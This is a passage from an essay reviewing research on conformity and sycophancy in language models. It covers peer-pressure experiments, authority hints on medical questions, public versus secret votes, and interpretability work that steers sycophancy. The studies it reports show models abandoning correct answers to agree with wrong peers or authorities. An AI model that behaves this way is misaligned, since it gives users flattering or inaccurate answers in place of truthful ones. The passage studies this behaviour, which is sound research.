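Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran almost exactly this test on six open models. Each model answered a question, saw six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and answered again. The researchers varied who appeared to be speaking and counted how often the models gave up a correct first answer.

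| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer in a corrupted log | 67.7% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the lines to experts added 13 points, but most of the effect occurred without any speaker. In a chat, an unattributed line could seem to come from the user, though the corrupted log makes this less likely. In a separate test on two of the models, calling the lines an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97% to 52%, which suggests that the models treated the lines as evidence. Yet about half the answers still changed when the lines were described as random, and so gave no evidence,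 which is hard to explain as deference to anyone.

These models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, but other work suggests the same thing. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Simply stating a wrong answer persuaded them 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for an appeal to what other people think.

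Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants judged the length of lines after hearing other people unanimously give a wrong answer, and some went along with the group. The models instead chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence. When ten other "participants" all preferred a word that the model sometimes chose anyway, the model chose it more often, by 49 percentage points. For words that the model had never chosen, the increase was 30 points if the meaning was close to that of its favourite word, 24 if it was somewhat close, and zero if it was distant. Pressure to fit in should have had some effect on the distant words too. The models apparently used the group's opinion to choose between answers that were already plausible.

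*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best opposing evidence. The researchers asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana, a question with no correct answer. They assigned each model a preference and told it that others wanted the opposite. Four of the six sided with the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. The others' opinions carried the same information in every version, so the models must have responded to the social situation.

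Even this doesn't show that a model has an urge to be accepted. People in novels and office emails also go along with the group more when others are watching, and a model that had learned the pattern would do the same. Researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different results, like the comparison of surveys of people and surveys of AIs. Promises might provide another. A promise normally binds only the person who made it, so if a model complied as readily after reading that a different assistant had agreed to the milder request as after agreeing to it itself, continuing a pattern would be the better explanation.

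### Looking inside the models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, could in principle provide more direct evidence, but its results so far conflict. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical exam questions followed by a wrong hint from someone of a stated rank. The models gave up correct answers more often when the rank was higher. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, they kept only 15 to 34% of their correct answers.

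A model processes text in a series of layers. In one of the three models, Gemma-2-9B, the hint had no measurable effect until a late layer, where the wrong answer suddenly overtook the right one. Adding the internal change that the physician's hint had caused on a question reproduced 63 to 82% of the switches across the three models, but adding the average of these changes over all questions had almost no effect. Joswin and her co-authors infer that the models have no general "trust more" signal. However, the hints pointed to different answer letters on different questions, so changes favouring A, B, C and D could cancel out in an average, which weakens the inference.

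*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rank. It found that models agreed with mistaken users whatever expertise they claimed, and that the models didn't represent authority internally. "I believe" influenced the models more than "they believe". The position of the hint in the prompt may explain part of the conflict, since Joswin and colleagues put it after the question and report that the earlier study put it before.

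Bito and colleagues compared the internal changes caused by a public ballot with those caused by better-informed peers. In the early layers of one Llama model, the two changes pointed in different directions. The researchers suggest that conforming to fit in and conforming to be right may have different mechanisms in the model, as they do in people. But the two prompts also contained different sentences, which would produce different activity in early layers anyway.

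The most informative method so far comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). Researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns responded to meaning as well as wording. For example, they changed when a user's stated dose of a painkiller rose from safe to dangerous and the rest of the message stayed the same. Strengthening or weakening a pattern also changed the model's behavior, including how sycophantic it was.

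The choice between human-like psychology and text patterns looks too simple. A model that learned to predict what a guilty or frightened character does next may have formed an internal representation of guilt or fear, and that representation may now affect its own answers. A defender of the comparison with magic could reasonably say that a representation with this effect is enough for the comparison to hold.

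Researchers could use the same method to test obligation. They could extract a pattern from stories about people who owe a favour, check whether it appears when a user does the model a favour, and see whether suppressing it makes the model refuse more often. If it does, a representation of obligation would be part of the reason the model complies. That still wouldn't show that the model feels obliged. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say that their emotion patterns don't imply any subjective experience.
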